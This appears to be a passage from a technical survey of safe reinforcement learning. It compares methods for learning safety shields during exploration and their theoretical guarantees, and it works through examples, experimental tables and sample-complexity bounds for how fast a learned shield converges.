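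Roderick and colleagues justify this by distinguishing two kinds of safe island. A true safe island has no safe way back, so even the best safe policy could not leave, while a false one has a safe way back that the agent has not yet confirmed. An agent that enters a false island may never find the evidence it needs to leave, and may receive too little reward forever. To admit only true islands, the learner would have to examine every possible way back from each island, which can take a lot of work. The return requirement avoids this work but permanently excludes true islands.

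Moldovan and Abbeel require only that an agent recalled at a random time can get home with at least a chosen probability. They consider guaranteed return too strict for most environments, because some very unlikely sequence of events can almost always break the system.

Even so, an agent may have to avoid a state from which it could certainly return. In another of their examples, the agent considers two models equally likely, and each has a different route home from the same state. A pessimistic shield that treats every pair separately is stricter still, because its worst case can close both routes at once, even though each model leaves one open.

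Jumping would remain blocked however much data the robot had about it, because its risk is exactly at the limit. Turchetta and colleagues allow for such borderline cases when they define complete exploration. The final set must include every place that an algorithm could certify with measurements accurate to within ε, and no place that it could not certify with perfect measurements. Places that it could certify only with more accurate measurements than ε may be included or left out.

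### Which losses reduce the reward

A learned shield can differ from the true one forever without hurting the agent's performance if the agent would not have used the safe state-action pairs that the learned shield leaves out.

Roderick and colleagues call a pair an edge of a set if its state appears in the set but the pair itself does not. The edges of the certified set are cross and jump for the robot that knows the graph, and just walk for the robot that knows only how to stay. Any route out of the certified set must begin with an edge, so certifying a pair further away has no effect until the agent can also reach that pair's state.

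Under qualitative safety, the true shield allows four pairs in the corridor. The robot that knows only how to stay certifies one of them and misses walk, back and staying on the island. Missing the island pair doesn't reduce the reward the robot can earn, whatever the rewards are, because the true qualitative shield doesn't let it reach the island either. Missing walk and back matters only if the robot gets some reward for going to C.

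Under a 5% limit, the cost depends on the reward on the island. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step it stays at the base and r for each step it stays on the island, and every other action earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the base for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Walking to C and crossing takes two steps and succeeds with probability 0.99, so it is worth

0.99 · 0.9² · r/(1 − 0.9) = 8.019 · r.

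Crossing is worthwhile only if r exceeds about 1.25. If r is 10, the robot can earn about 80.2 under the true shield, but the pessimistic learner earns only 10. If r is 1.1, the same pair is missing, but the robot loses nothing by staying at its base because crossing would earn only about 8.8.

An agent can sometimes find out that it doesn't need the safe actions it hasn't certified. The algorithm of Roderick and colleagues, which assumes that the rewards are known, computes the best policy under the most favourable model that still fits the data. It then checks whether every state-action pair this policy might use is certified. If so, the agent can follow the policy safely, and either earns as much as the model predicts or collects data that correct the model.

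In the most favourable model of the corridor, crossing succeeds almost every time. If r is 1, crossing is worth at most 8.1, so the best policy is to stay at the base, and the robot can determine that no blocked action would earn more. If r is 10, the best policy in this model includes crossing, which the shield blocks. The robot then cannot determine whether it is missing a reward of about 80 or avoiding an action that would almost certainly end in the pit.

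## What prior knowledge lets certification spread to untried actions?

A learner that takes only certified actions can extend its shield to untried actions only if data about one state-action pair also rule out outcomes of another. This requires an assumption that links the pairs, for example that neighbouring patches of ground have similar heights, or that an action has similar effects in similar places. Published methods differ in what link they assume and in how far the shield provably spreads. Most also keep the agent where it can return to its starting area.

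### Keeping a way back

An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Many exploration algorithms assume this, but a helicopter that crashes while learning cannot return to the air. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require only that, when the agent is recalled, a single return policy can bring it back to its starting state with probability at least δ, averaged over the agent's beliefs about the dynamics.

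In the terrain problems, the unknowns are the heights of squares on a map. A square's height affects every move into or out of it, and the agent can see the heights of neighbouring squares, so it learns the outcomes of several untried moves from a single observation.

Deciding whether any policy meets the constraint is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel enforce a stricter condition that is easier to check. They replace the uncertain transition probabilities by their averages and deduct a penalty for the uncertainty. Suppose the step home always works in 80% of the terrains the agent considers possible and never works in the other 20%. The true chance of getting home is 0.8. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and the agent can keep trying, so without a penalty it would expect to get home with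 certainty. The penalty is 2 · 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and the estimated chance v satisfies

v = 0.8 + 0.2 · v − 0.32,

which gives v = 0.6. The method thus assumes a 40% risk where the true risk is 20%, an error on the safe side.

They tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. After 15,000 steps, they measured how much the rover had reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map. Without a safety constraint the reduction was 3,214, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. With δ = 0.98 it was 7,680, and with δ = 0.70 it was 35,975. The constraint improved exploration because it kept the rover mobile. But there is no theorem about which part of the terrain the rover eventually covers.

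Later methods define the ability to return in terms of sets instead of policies. A state is returnable to a set if the agent can get back to the set from it without passing through an unsafe state. Roderick and colleagues call a closed set communicating if the agent can travel between any two of its states without leaving the set. An agent in a communicating set can return to any state-action pair in it whenever it needs more data.

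### SafeMDP: known moves, unknown dangers

SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, is for an agent that already knows which state each action leads to. Every state s has an unknown safety value r(s), which must not fall below a threshold h, and the agent gets a noisy measurement of r(s) when it visits s.

Two assumptions let the agent use a measurement in one place to learn about others. The first is a Gaussian-process prior, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at nearby points are correlated. The prior's kernel sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. After each measurement, the agent can compute an interval for the safety value of every state, visited or not. The second assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which means that r changes by at most L per unit of distance.

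Turchetta and colleagues use these assumptions to define what a careful agent could hope to certify. Let S be a set of safe states whose values the agent knows to within ε. One round of expansion adds a state s if it meets three conditions:

1. Some state s′ in S has r(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h, where d is the distance. The value at s′ is then high enough to guarantee that s is safe too.
2. A single action leads from S to s.
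3. The agent can get from s back to S through states that meet the first condition or already belong to S.

Repeating this from the initial set S₀ until nothing changes gives the safe reachable set up to ε. Suppose L is 0.2 per metre and the value at some place is 0.45 above the threshold. With perfect measurements, everything within 2.25 metres of that place is guaranteed to be safe. With ε = 0.1, the distance shrinks to 1.75 metres, so a state two metres away may remain uncertified.

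SafeMDP picks the state with the widest interval among the certified states where a favourable measurement would certify something new. The agent travels there by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement. SafeMDP stops when none of these states has an interval wider than ε. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state. With the same probability, after finitely many measurements, the certified set contains the safe reachable set up to ε and lies within the safe reachable set for ε = 0.

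Even the set for ε = 0 can be smaller than the true shield, because it leaves out places with no safe way back and places whose safety the agent cannot infer from their neighbours. If the only route to a safe plateau runs along a ridge where every value is exactly h, the agent cannot use measurements on the ridge to certify the first step beyond it, so the plateau stays uncertified.

In a Mars simulation by Turchetta and colleagues, on a 120 by 70 metre map with a hill and a crater, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe climb. A version that didn't check for a safe way back soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A version that ignored the slopes went over the edge of the crater. Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence intervals than their theorem requires, aiming for safety at each step separately,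 so the theorem does not cover the result.

### When the agent does not know where actions lead

For deterministic environments with unknown moves, Bıyık and colleagues apply the continuity assumption to the outcomes of actions. Taking the same action in two states leads to outcomes that differ by at most L_s times the distance between the states. Taking two actions in the same state leads to outcomes that differ by at most L_a times the distance between the actions.

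Every observed transition therefore limits every untried pair. If action a′ in state s′ led to s″, the outcome of a in s lies in a ball around s″ with radius

L_s · d(s, s′) + L_a · d(a, a′).

The possible outcomes of (s, a) are the states that lie in every one of these balls. A pair is safe if all its possible outcomes are safe, and a new state is safe if it has at least one safe action.

As an example, suppose a robot moves along a row of numbered tiles by pushing itself with different strengths, where a negative number means a push to the left. Let L_s = 1 and L_a = 2. Tiles 4 to 7 are certified. The robot has seen that from tile 4, push 1 leads to tile 5 and push 3 to tile 7, and that from tile 7, push −2 leads to tile 5. It can now reason as follows:

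1. *Push 2 from tile 4.* By comparison with push 1, the outcome is within two tiles of 5, so between 3 and 7. By comparison with push 3, it is between 5 and 9. Both can hold only for tiles 5 to 7, which are all certified, so this push is safe. Neither observation would have been enough alone.
2. *Push −2 from tile 8.* The same push from tile 7 led to tile 5, so from tile 8 it leads to 4, 5 or 6. The robot therefore has a way back from tile 8, and the tile becomes certified before the robot has ever been there.
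3. *Push 3 from tile 5.* The same push from tile 4 led to tile 7, so the outcome is 6, 7 or 8. Before the second step this push would have been blocked because of tile 8. Now it is safe, and the robot can visit tile 8 and collect data there.

If the two constants are large enough, the agent is guaranteed never to enter an unsafe state, with no probability of error. However, Bıyık and colleagues do not prove that the certified set grows to its largest possible size.

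Choosing the actions that immediately enlarge the certified set the most also works poorly. In a simulation of a robot jumping on hilly ground, an agent that did this progressed quickly in one direction and then stayed near that edge, even when given 2,000 actions. The paper's algorithm picks the action expected to rule out the largest number of possible outcomes per step, wherever they are. It did better, but none of the methods had certified the whole safe region after 600 actions.

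### Alternating between the zone and the model

Yang, Zheng and Li do have a convergence theorem. As before, their model lists the possible next states of each pair, and a feasible zone is a closed and safe set of pairs. The algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, repeats three steps:

1. Compute the largest feasible zone under the current model.
2. Explore that zone completely, so that the list of every pair in it shrinks to the one true next state.
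3. For pairs outside the zone, remove every next state that contradicts the Lipschitz assumption, given the other lists.

The lists must include the true next state from the beginning, and the assumed Lipschitz constant must be at least the true one. Yang, Zheng and Li also assume that exploration can start from any chosen state, so they do not need a way back, and a zone may include regions that the agent could not leave.

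The lists can only get shorter, and a zone that is feasible under longer lists stays feasible under shorter ones, so the zones can only grow. Because there are finitely many states and actions, the lists and zones eventually stop changing. When neither changes in a full round, the algorithm has reached the equilibrium between zone and model. The theorem therefore guarantees the explorable maximum feasible zone, not the true shield.

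The third step is the difficult one. A next state for one pair is possible only if we can choose next states for all the other pairs so that the choices together satisfy the Lipschitz bound. Yang, Zheng and Li express this as a graph. Each vertex is a candidate transition, and an edge joins two transitions of different pairs if they are compatible. A transition is possible exactly when it belongs to a clique, a set of vertices all joined to each other, with one vertex for every pair in the model. Finding cliques is NP-hard in general, and Yang, Zheng and Li know of no efficient method for graphs of this type.

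The practical version uses a simpler test, which removes a transition if some other pair has no remaining next state compatible with it. For comparisons with explored pairs, this amounts to the rule of intersecting balls, but the test also compares unexplored pairs with each other. It removes only impossible transitions, so safety does not suffer. However, it fails to remove transitions that are compatible with each other pair separately but not with all of them together, so the zone may stop growing too early.

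They tested this version on three simulated tasks: a double integrator (an object that the agent speeds up or slows down along a line), a pendulum, and a unicycle that must avoid an obstacle. The table's last column gives the share of the largest feasible zone under the true dynamics. This zone is the qualitative true shield.

| Task and assumptions | Rounds until it stopped | Share of the true shield |
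|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, true constant 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator, constant set to 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator, constant set to 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator, no exactly known region at the start | 1 | 0.04% |
| Pendulum, default constant 3 | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum, constant set to 4 | 1 | 8.55% |
| Unicycle | 10 | 95.78% |

No run violated a constraint, so the learned shield can become exact without an unsafe trial, but small changes in the assumptions can keep it from becoming exact. On the double integrator, with a constant set 16% above its true value, the algorithm found only about 1% of the shield instead of all of it. For the pendulum, Yang, Zheng and Li cannot tell whether the explorable zone is that small or whether the simpler test stopped too early. For the double integrator, they also used the true next states to build the initial lists,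 drawing a circle of possible next states around each true one. The size of these circles mattered little, since the algorithm still found the whole shield, in 11 rounds, with a radius of 10 instead of 2.

### Analogies for random outcomes

When outcomes are random, each state-action pair has a distribution over next states, which a single observation can't determine. Roderick and colleagues link pairs by analogies. For any two pairs, the agent is given a rule that matches the next states of one with those of the other, and a number Δ that bounds the sum of the absolute differences between the matched probabilities. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet above the ground before walking a high one. A step changes the walker's position in the same way on both ropes, so Δ is zero even if the ropes are far apart.

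An interval for a well-tested pair carries over to a similar pair if the learner widens it by Δ. Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) treats a support as settled once the total width is below p_min/2. With p_min = 0.01, Δ = 0.0025 and four states, its formula requires about 1.8 million visits to the well-tested pair at 95% confidence. But if Δ is below p_min, a next state cannot be possible for one pair and impossible for the other, so the two supports must match. Fewer than 450 visits would then settle both.

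The theory has five assumptions:

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The agent starts with a safe, communicating set of pairs. | It has no safe first step, or it may get stuck in one part of the set. |
| All pairs with a safe way back to this set form a communicating set. | The agent would have to match a policy that uses places it cannot safely reach. |
| Inside a communicating set, the agent can reach any state within a polynomial number of steps with probability at least one half. | Trips to the pairs that provide the data could take exponentially long. |
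| The agent knows p_min. | No finite number of visits settles a support. |
| Whatever safe set the agent has reached, each safe edge of it has a return route made up of pairs that resemble pairs inside the set. | The set may stop growing, and the agent may earn too little for ever. |

The safety proof depends on the first and fourth assumptions and on correct analogies. The others are there to ensure that the agent eventually does well. (To illustrate a failure of the third, Roderick and colleagues describe a walk that goes left or right with equal probability. Such a walk needs only about n² steps to cover a distance of n. An exponential delay requires a drift in the wrong direction.)

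To enlarge the safe set, ASE takes all outside pairs that are not immediately dangerous and whose supports are settled. It then removes pairs in three ways:

1. It removes those that the agent could not reach from the current safe set.
2. It removes those from which the agent has no chance of getting back.
3. It removes those that may lead to a state with no remaining action.

The algorithm repeats this until nothing changes and certifies the rest. The last two conditions together guarantee that an agent that keeps trying to return succeeds with probability one. It cannot leave the enlarged set by accident, and from every state in the set it has some chance of getting back within a limited number of steps.

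Analogies would let the robot that knows only how to stay at its base leave it. Suppose the robot also has a padded practice corridor, where it can safely practise walking in and coming back, and these two actions correspond exactly to *walk* and *back* in the real corridor. After enough practice, it knows that *walk* leads to C and *back* leads to B. ASE then certifies the two actions together. It could not certify *walk* alone, because C would have no certified action, or *back* alone, because the robot could not reach C.

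ASE never certifies *cross*, since it allows no risk, but a shield that allows a 5% risk could use the same transfer. Suppose the robot practises crossing above a soft mat, and the analogy with the real crossing has Δ = 0.02. The probability of a fall can then differ between the two crossings by at most half of Δ, or 0.01, so the robot must show that its risk of falling in the practice crossing is at most 4%. With the Clopper–Pearson interval, 91 practice crossings without a fall are enough. The robot could then certify the real crossing without first risking a real fall.

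ASE tries to certify more pairs only when the best policy under the most favourable model leaves the safe set. It then traces possible ways back from that exit and tries the certified counterparts of the pairs it knows too little about. If it has no certified counterparts to try, it gives up that exit and plans again. Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action and, on all but a polynomial number of steps, earns nearly as much reward as the best policy with a safe way back. The theorem does not cover safe pairs that this reward does not require.

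They tested ASE in a grid world with five islands surrounded by dangerous cells, and in a platform game where a wrong jump ends in a fall. In both, ASE and the other safe methods never reached an unsafe state. Three standard algorithms without a shield, which also used the analogies, did so often:

| Algorithm without a shield | Unsafe states reached, grid world (average) | Unsafe states reached, platform game (average) |
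|---|---|---|
| Model-based interval estimation | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Random exploration at a fixed rate | 915 | 768 |

ASE also took far fewer clearly suboptimal actions than the other safe methods. In the platform game, it explored only the right-hand side of the starting area, the part relevant to its route, whereas a safe version of R-max explored more widely.

### Gaussian-process shields with a backup controller

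Robots usually have continuous states, such as positions and speeds, which cannot be listed in a table. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, build a shield for such systems while the agent learns. They use Gaussian processes to predict the change in each coordinate of the state, so observing a transition from one state also improves predictions for nearby states. The agent also receives a backup controller and an invariant set, a safe region that the system never leaves under this controller.

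Before each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took its chosen action once and the backup controller then took over for N steps. For each predicted step, it computes an ellipsoid that contains the state with high probability. The shield allows the action if all ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the system ends up in the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts immediately. Goodall and Belardinelli bound the risk of a whole run by adding up the risks accepted at each step, so a run of 1,000 steps with a risk of one in 10,000 per step is safe with probability at least 0.9. Confirming such a small risk by simulation would take about 46,000 runs for every action, so they compute the ellipsoids by formula.

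Their theorems prove that the shield is safe, but not that it will allow more actions as data accumulate. More data usually shrink the ellipsoids, which lets the shield allow more actions, but nothing guarantees that an allowed action stays allowed or that the shield reaches a particular set. Even with a perfect model, it would not generally equal the true shield, because it accepts only situations that this particular backup controller can recover from within N steps, and a better controller might recover from others.

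The safety theorem assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary safety violations early in training, before the models were well calibrated. By the end of training, the shield had a measured safety probability of 1 in all ten environments. In one of them, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step, and the robot earned the full reward for staying upright.

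### What each method reaches

| Method | Dynamics | Prior knowledge | Set provably reached | Equal to the true shield? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | random, unknown | a belief that links different states | none; the theorem bounds the chance of getting home | not comparable, because safety belongs to policies |
| Turchetta and colleagues (SafeMDP) | deterministic, known; dangers unknown | kernel, Lipschitz constant, safe starting set | at least the safe reachable set up to ε | only if every safe place has a way back and its neighbours can vouch for it |
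| Bıyık and colleagues | deterministic, unknown | two Lipschitz constants, safe starting set with known routes | none | no guarantee |
| Yang, Zheng and Li | deterministic, unknown | initial lists of next states, Lipschitz constant | explorable maximum feasible zone, if the pruning is exact | sometimes: 100% on one task, 52% on another |
| Roderick and colleagues (ASE) | random, unknown | analogies, p_min, safe starting set | enough pairs for a nearly optimal reward | generally not; it omits one-way regions and pairs the reward does not require |
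| Goodall and Belardinelli | continuous with noise, unknown | kernel, backup controller, invariant set | none | generally not; the backup controller limits it |

None of these methods is guaranteed to learn the true shield in general. Two of them have a theorem about the set itself, but whether that set equals the true shield depends on the assumed link reaching every safe state-action pair.

### Do the assumptions presuppose the answer?

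Researchers argue that some prior knowledge is unavoidable, even if a Lipschitz constant or a list of analogies arguably gives the agent much of what it was supposed to learn. Turchetta and colleagues point out that if safety can change abruptly from one place to the next, no agent can know that an unvisited place is safe. Roderick and colleagues make the same point about the agent's first and later steps. Yang, Zheng and Li argue that without a model, an agent can discover dangerous transitions only by causing them.

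The no-growth proof for pessimistic shields confirms this reply. But the reply shows only that the agent needs some link between pairs, not that any particular link holds. The link need not be continuity, since the two tightropes can be far apart.

How much an assumption takes for granted depends on where it comes from. Moldovan and Abbeel's prior height map came from orbital images, so the rover did not have to risk anything to obtain it. Yang, Zheng and Li suggest similar sources for an initial model, such as plausible ranges for a robot's mass and friction. In these cases the agent starts with independent evidence and learns the details itself.

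The fifth assumption of Roderick and colleagues is more vulnerable to the objection. It says that any safe set the agent reaches contains actions similar enough to those needed to return from every safe exit. This comes close to assuming that the set never stops growing too early, which a proof of complete exploration would have to establish. They acknowledge that the assumption may seem stringent but defend it as necessary, because the best safe policy might pass through any part of the safe region. The safety proof does not use the assumption, so if it fails, the agent loses reward but remains safe.

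A wrong similarity assumption, by contrast, can cause harm, and the agent may be unable to detect it. Suppose tile 8 in the row of tiles is icy, so that push −2 sends the robot into a hole instead of back towards tile 5. All transitions between tiles 4 and 7 still fit L_s = 1, so the robot certifies tile 8 as before, goes there, and has no safe way back. Data from inside the certified set can show that a constant is too small if two observed outcomes differ by more than the constant permits, but they cannot show that it is large enough outside the set.

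Yang, Zheng and Li note that a wrong model is still safe if its worst case is at least as bad as the truth, which is a reason to choose a large constant. But in their double integrator example, a constant 16% too large left almost nothing to explore. When the true constant is unknown, they recommend starting with an overestimate and lowering it until the result is reasonable, but never below the true value. The user cannot judge when to stop from the growth of the zone, because a constant that is too low also makes the zone grow.

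## How fast does the whole shield converge?

Suppose that analogies, resets or occasional unshielded moves let an agent collect data on every pair that matters. The time until its learned shield is exact then depends on the number of visits n each pair needs, the average number of steps t to return to a pair, and the number of rounds R in which the shield grows. If certified pairs stay certified, each round of growth adds at least one pair, so R is at most the number of pairs K.

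A crude bound on the number of steps is R · K · n · t, which assumes that the agent collects all its data again in every round. A learner that keeps its counts needs at most n visits per pair in total, so K · n · t steps are enough on average, and the rounds add only waiting time. Brorholt and colleagues recompute their shield every 1,000 episodes, so a run of 10,000 episodes uses ten shields, and the certified set can grow at most nine times. If 20 pairs can only be certified one after another, such a run is too short, however much data the agent collects per episode.

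### Visits per pair

Since total-variation errors of at most η per pair add up to at most hη over h steps, a learned shield is exact once η is below gap/h. Inserting this into Strehl and Littman's count, with K uncertain pairs that have at most k next states each, gives

n ≥ h² · ln(K(2ᵏ − 2)/δ) / (2 · gap²).

Doubling the horizon or halving the gap quadruples the number of visits needed. This count is for a shield that uses the observed frequencies. A pessimistic shield needs about four times as many visits, because the observed frequencies may differ from the true probabilities by η, and the worst model may differ from the observed frequencies by another η.

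Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, prove a bound in which the error grows only with the square root of the horizon. They study agents that must keep a total cost below a limit with a given probability, and they measure model errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how easily data can tell two distributions apart. With probability at least 1 − δ, the divergence d between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities satisfies, for every pair,

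d ≤ ((k − 1) · ln(n + 1) + ln(K/δ)) / n.

Divergences add up along a run, so the distributions of whole runs over h steps differ by at most h · d. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on probabilities: no policy's safety probability can be off by more than √(h · d/2). Lu and Yi do not discuss shields, but the bound holds for every policy at once, including the safest one after each action, so it also applies to the values that a threshold shield compares with its limit. The shield is exact once √(h · d/2) is below the gap, which requires

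n ≥ h · ((k − 1) · ln(n + 1) + ln(K/δ)) / (2 · gap²).

The table compares the two counts for 100 uncertain pairs with two next states each, a gap of 0.01 and 95% confidence. Brorholt and colleagues tested all the horizons in the table except the single step. In a real model the gap would change with the horizon, but here it stays fixed.

| Horizon h | Visits per pair, from the bound hη | Visits per pair, from the bound √(h · d/2) |
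|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41,500 | 95,300 |
| 6 | 1.5 million | 0.63 million |
| 25 | 26 million | 2.8 million |
| 100 | 415 million | 12 million |
| 200 | 1.66 billion | 25 million |

Even the smaller counts far exceed the number of samples used in typical experiments. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew at most 20,000 samples per pair. For a horizon of 100 steps in this example, that many samples only bound the error by 0.21. With a 5% limit, every allowed pair is within 0.05 of the threshold, so the bound could not confirm that any of them is allowed.

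A simple example shows why growth in proportion to h is natural and why no method can avoid it. Suppose a robot on the ground can stay there or step onto a platform that it cannot leave, and the shield looks 100 steps ahead from the moment the robot is on the platform. If the platform gives way with probability 0.0004 per step, the robot survives 100 steps with probability 0.961, and a shield with a 5% limit allows it to step on. If the probability is 0.0006, the robot survives with probability 0.942, and the shield blocks the step. Over 12,500 steps on the platform, with a reset after every fall, the expected number of falls is 5 in the safer case and 7.5 in the other. Chance shifts these numbers by about 2.5, so any learner still confuses the two cases fairly often. If the horizon is 200 steps and the gap between the survival probabilities is the same, the per-step probabilities are half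 as large, and it takes 25,000 steps to tell the cases apart equally well. If the horizon stays at 100 steps and the gap is halved, it takes 50,000.

So h/gap² is the right order for this kind of decision. The table's figure of 12 million visits is about a thousand times 12,500, partly because the general bound has to cover 100 pairs at high confidence and partly because it doesn't use the fact that falls are rare.

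### How small can the gap be?

A positive gap can be extremely small. Suppose all transition probabilities are multiples of 0.01. A safety probability over h steps is a sum of products of h such numbers, so it is a multiple of 100⁻ʰ. If it differs from a threshold of 0.95, the gap is at least 100⁻ʰ, but for ten steps this lower bound is only 10⁻²⁰.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar bound for the difference between the best and next-best policies when maximizing the probability of reaching a target. For a model the size of the corridor, with four states, three actions and probabilities in hundredths, the formula gives about 2 · 10⁻⁵⁸. The probabilities of reaching the island from C by crossing and by jumping actually differ by 0.04.

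Large models probably have small gaps even without such extreme cases. If the safety probabilities of K pairs were scattered at random between 0 and 1, the closest one would be about 1/(2K) from the threshold on average. The gap would be around 0.005 for 100 pairs and 0.00005 for 10,000, so each pair in the larger model would need 10,000 times as many visits. But most pairs are much further from the threshold, so the learner classifies them correctly much earlier. With a horizon of 100 steps and the assumptions of the table, 0.66 million visits per pair are enough to classify correctly every pair more than 0.04 from the threshold, while a distance of 0.01 requires 12 million.

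A learner doesn't need to know in advance the gap between the best policy and the next best. The algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues works in stages. In stage k it assumes that no nonzero transition probability is below 1/2ᵏ and collects enough data to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. Once k is large enough, the assumption is true and 1/2ᵏ is smaller than the gap, so every successful stage returns an optimal policy. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail.

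The same scheme would work for a threshold shield with a positive gap if the agent can keep collecting data on every pair. But the learner would never detect that it had passed the decisive stage, and in earlier stages, while its assumed p_min was still too high, it could certify dangerous pairs. Decisions can be correct long before the learner can prove that they are. In one of the benchmarks of Palasamudram and colleagues, the policies were already optimal from the second stage, but the computed bounds on their value only began to close at around the sixteenth.

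### Getting back to a pair

Visits also take time because the agent has to travel. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, bound the time an agent needs to reach a target when it follows a fixed policy that gets there with certainty from every state. Let D be the largest number of steps on a shortest path from any state to the target. Each step of such a path has probability at least p_min, so from anywhere the agent reaches the target within D steps with probability at least p_min^D. If it fails, it has the same chance over the next D steps. The expected time is therefore at most

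D / p_min^D.

D can be as large as the number of states minus one, so the bound is exponential in the number of states. Convergence is this slow in some environments. Suppose a robot climbs a staircase of ten steps, each attempt to go up one step succeeds with probability one half, and each failure sends it back to the bottom. It needs 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 attempts on average to reach the top. With 30 steps it would need about 2.1 billion. If a failure left the robot where it was, ten steps would take 20 attempts on average. The bound is 10,240 for both ten-step staircases, because it depends only on D and p_min.

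In the seven test models of Akshay and colleagues, the longest expected time to the target ranged from about 3 steps to 10,667. The highest value came from a 100-state model with one rare transition on the way to the target. For a shield learner, t also depends on the current shield, because a detour around blocked pairs may be long. If the agent never leaves the shield and can never certify a way to a pair, t is infinite for that pair.

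### From model error to lost reward

A budget shield never has to match the true one exactly, so its rate of convergence concerns the reward that the agent loses. Theorem 4 of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bounds this loss relative to the best policy that is safe in the true model. If the total return always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most

2B · ( e/(e + p − β₀) + ηH/(κ + ηH) ),

where p is the limit on the risk of a whole run.

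The fraction with the certificate error e already appears in the optimality theorem for uncertain models. Here e is the largest error in the shield's estimates of the lowest achievable risk, and β₀ is the estimate at the start. This error comes from stopping the computation early, so more computing time removes it without new data.

The other fraction measures the effect of limited data. Here η is the largest total-variation distance between the true probabilities and any model in the learned set. H is an upper limit on the average time until a run is decided, meaning that it has either become unsafe or entered a region where it will stay safe. The slack κ is the margin of some cautious policy whose risk is at most p − κ in every learned model. (It has nothing to do with the fallback margin κ of Brorholt and colleagues.) The proof shows how the three quantities combine:

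1. Run the best safe policy in the true model and in a learned model side by side, with the same random choices wherever possible. At each step, the two runs separate with probability at most η.
2. A separation matters only if it happens before the run is decided. The policy's risk in the two models therefore differs by at most ηH, and in the worst learned model it is at most p + ηH.
3. To bring the risk back down to p, toss a biased coin once at the start. With probability r, follow the cautious policy for the whole run, and otherwise the best one. Solving (1 − r)(p + ηH) + r(p − κ) = p gives r = ηH/(κ + ηH).
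4. The mixed policy is safe in every learned model, so a shield without certificate error allows it. It departs from the best policy in at most a fraction r of runs and loses at most 2B in each of them.

In the corridor, a run is decided within two steps, so H = 2. With a 5% limit on the whole run, the slack is 0.05, because staying at the base carries no risk in any model. With Hoeffding intervals for crossing and jumping at 95% joint confidence, η is at most about 2.96/√n.

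| Samples of each uncertain pair | Model error η | Fraction of runs given to the cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0296 | 54% |
| 1 million | 0.00296 | 11% |
| 100 million | 0.000296 | 1.2% |

When ηH is larger than κ, the bound is of little use. When ηH is much smaller than κ, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing the loss tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. Without any slack, r is 1 for every positive η, and more data does not improve the bound.

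The size of H is usually unknown. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues propose the conservative value N/q^N, where N is the number of states after adding the automaton for the safety formula and q is a lower bound on the transition probabilities in the learned models. As with the travel time, this assumes the worst case, in which the only way to a decision passes through every state and each step has the smallest possible probability. For the corridor with a two-state automaton, N is 8, and with q = 0.01 the formula gives 8 · 10¹⁶ instead of 2. With this value, the bound would require about 2 · 10³⁷ samples per pair just to bring r down to one half.

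A separate bound for discounted returns avoids H. If γ is the discount factor, Z the largest reward per step and T any number of steps, the loss is at most 2Z/(1 − γ) times

e/(e + p − β₀) + γᵀ + (Tη + Δ)/(κ + Tη + Δ).

The comparison policy becomes cautious after T steps, so later rewards make up at most a share γᵀ of the total, and model errors accumulate over only T steps. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.05, η = 0.00001 and the other errors at zero, the sum is smallest at T ≈ 400, where it is about 0.09.

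But Δ, the largest error in the lowest achievable risk over an unlimited horizon, can be large even when η is tiny. In the waiting room with an exit and a trapdoor, swapping the two probabilities gives η = 0.000002 but triples the risk. The bound has no exponential term only because it treats Δ as given.

### Counting the travel as well

The theorem of Roderick and colleagues includes the steps the agent spends travelling and practising. Their algorithm ASE, which extends its safe set through analogies, acts suboptimally on at most

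O( H · m · |S||A| · ln(1/δ) / (ε(1 − γ)) )

steps, where a step is suboptimal if the agent's expected future return is more than ε below that of the best policy with a safe way back. Here, H is a planning horizon and m is the number of visits after which ASE stops updating a pair:

m = O( (|S| + ln(|S||A|/a)) / a² ), with a the smallest of p_min, ε(1 − γ)² and 1/H².

The number a is the accuracy the model needs. The term p_min ensures that the agent can tell impossible transitions from rare ones, ε(1 − γ)² keeps the error in the return small, and 1/H² keeps the model accurate enough for journeys within the safe set. H has to be at least of order L · log L and long enough for later rewards to be negligible. Here L is the communication time, the number of steps that the assumptions allow for a journey within a safe set.

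The communication time affects the bound twice, because longer journeys take more steps and require a more accurate model. When 1/H² is the smallest of the three terms, m grows like H⁴ and the bound like H⁵, so doubling H multiplies the bound by 32. When p_min is the smallest, halving it multiplies the bound by about four.

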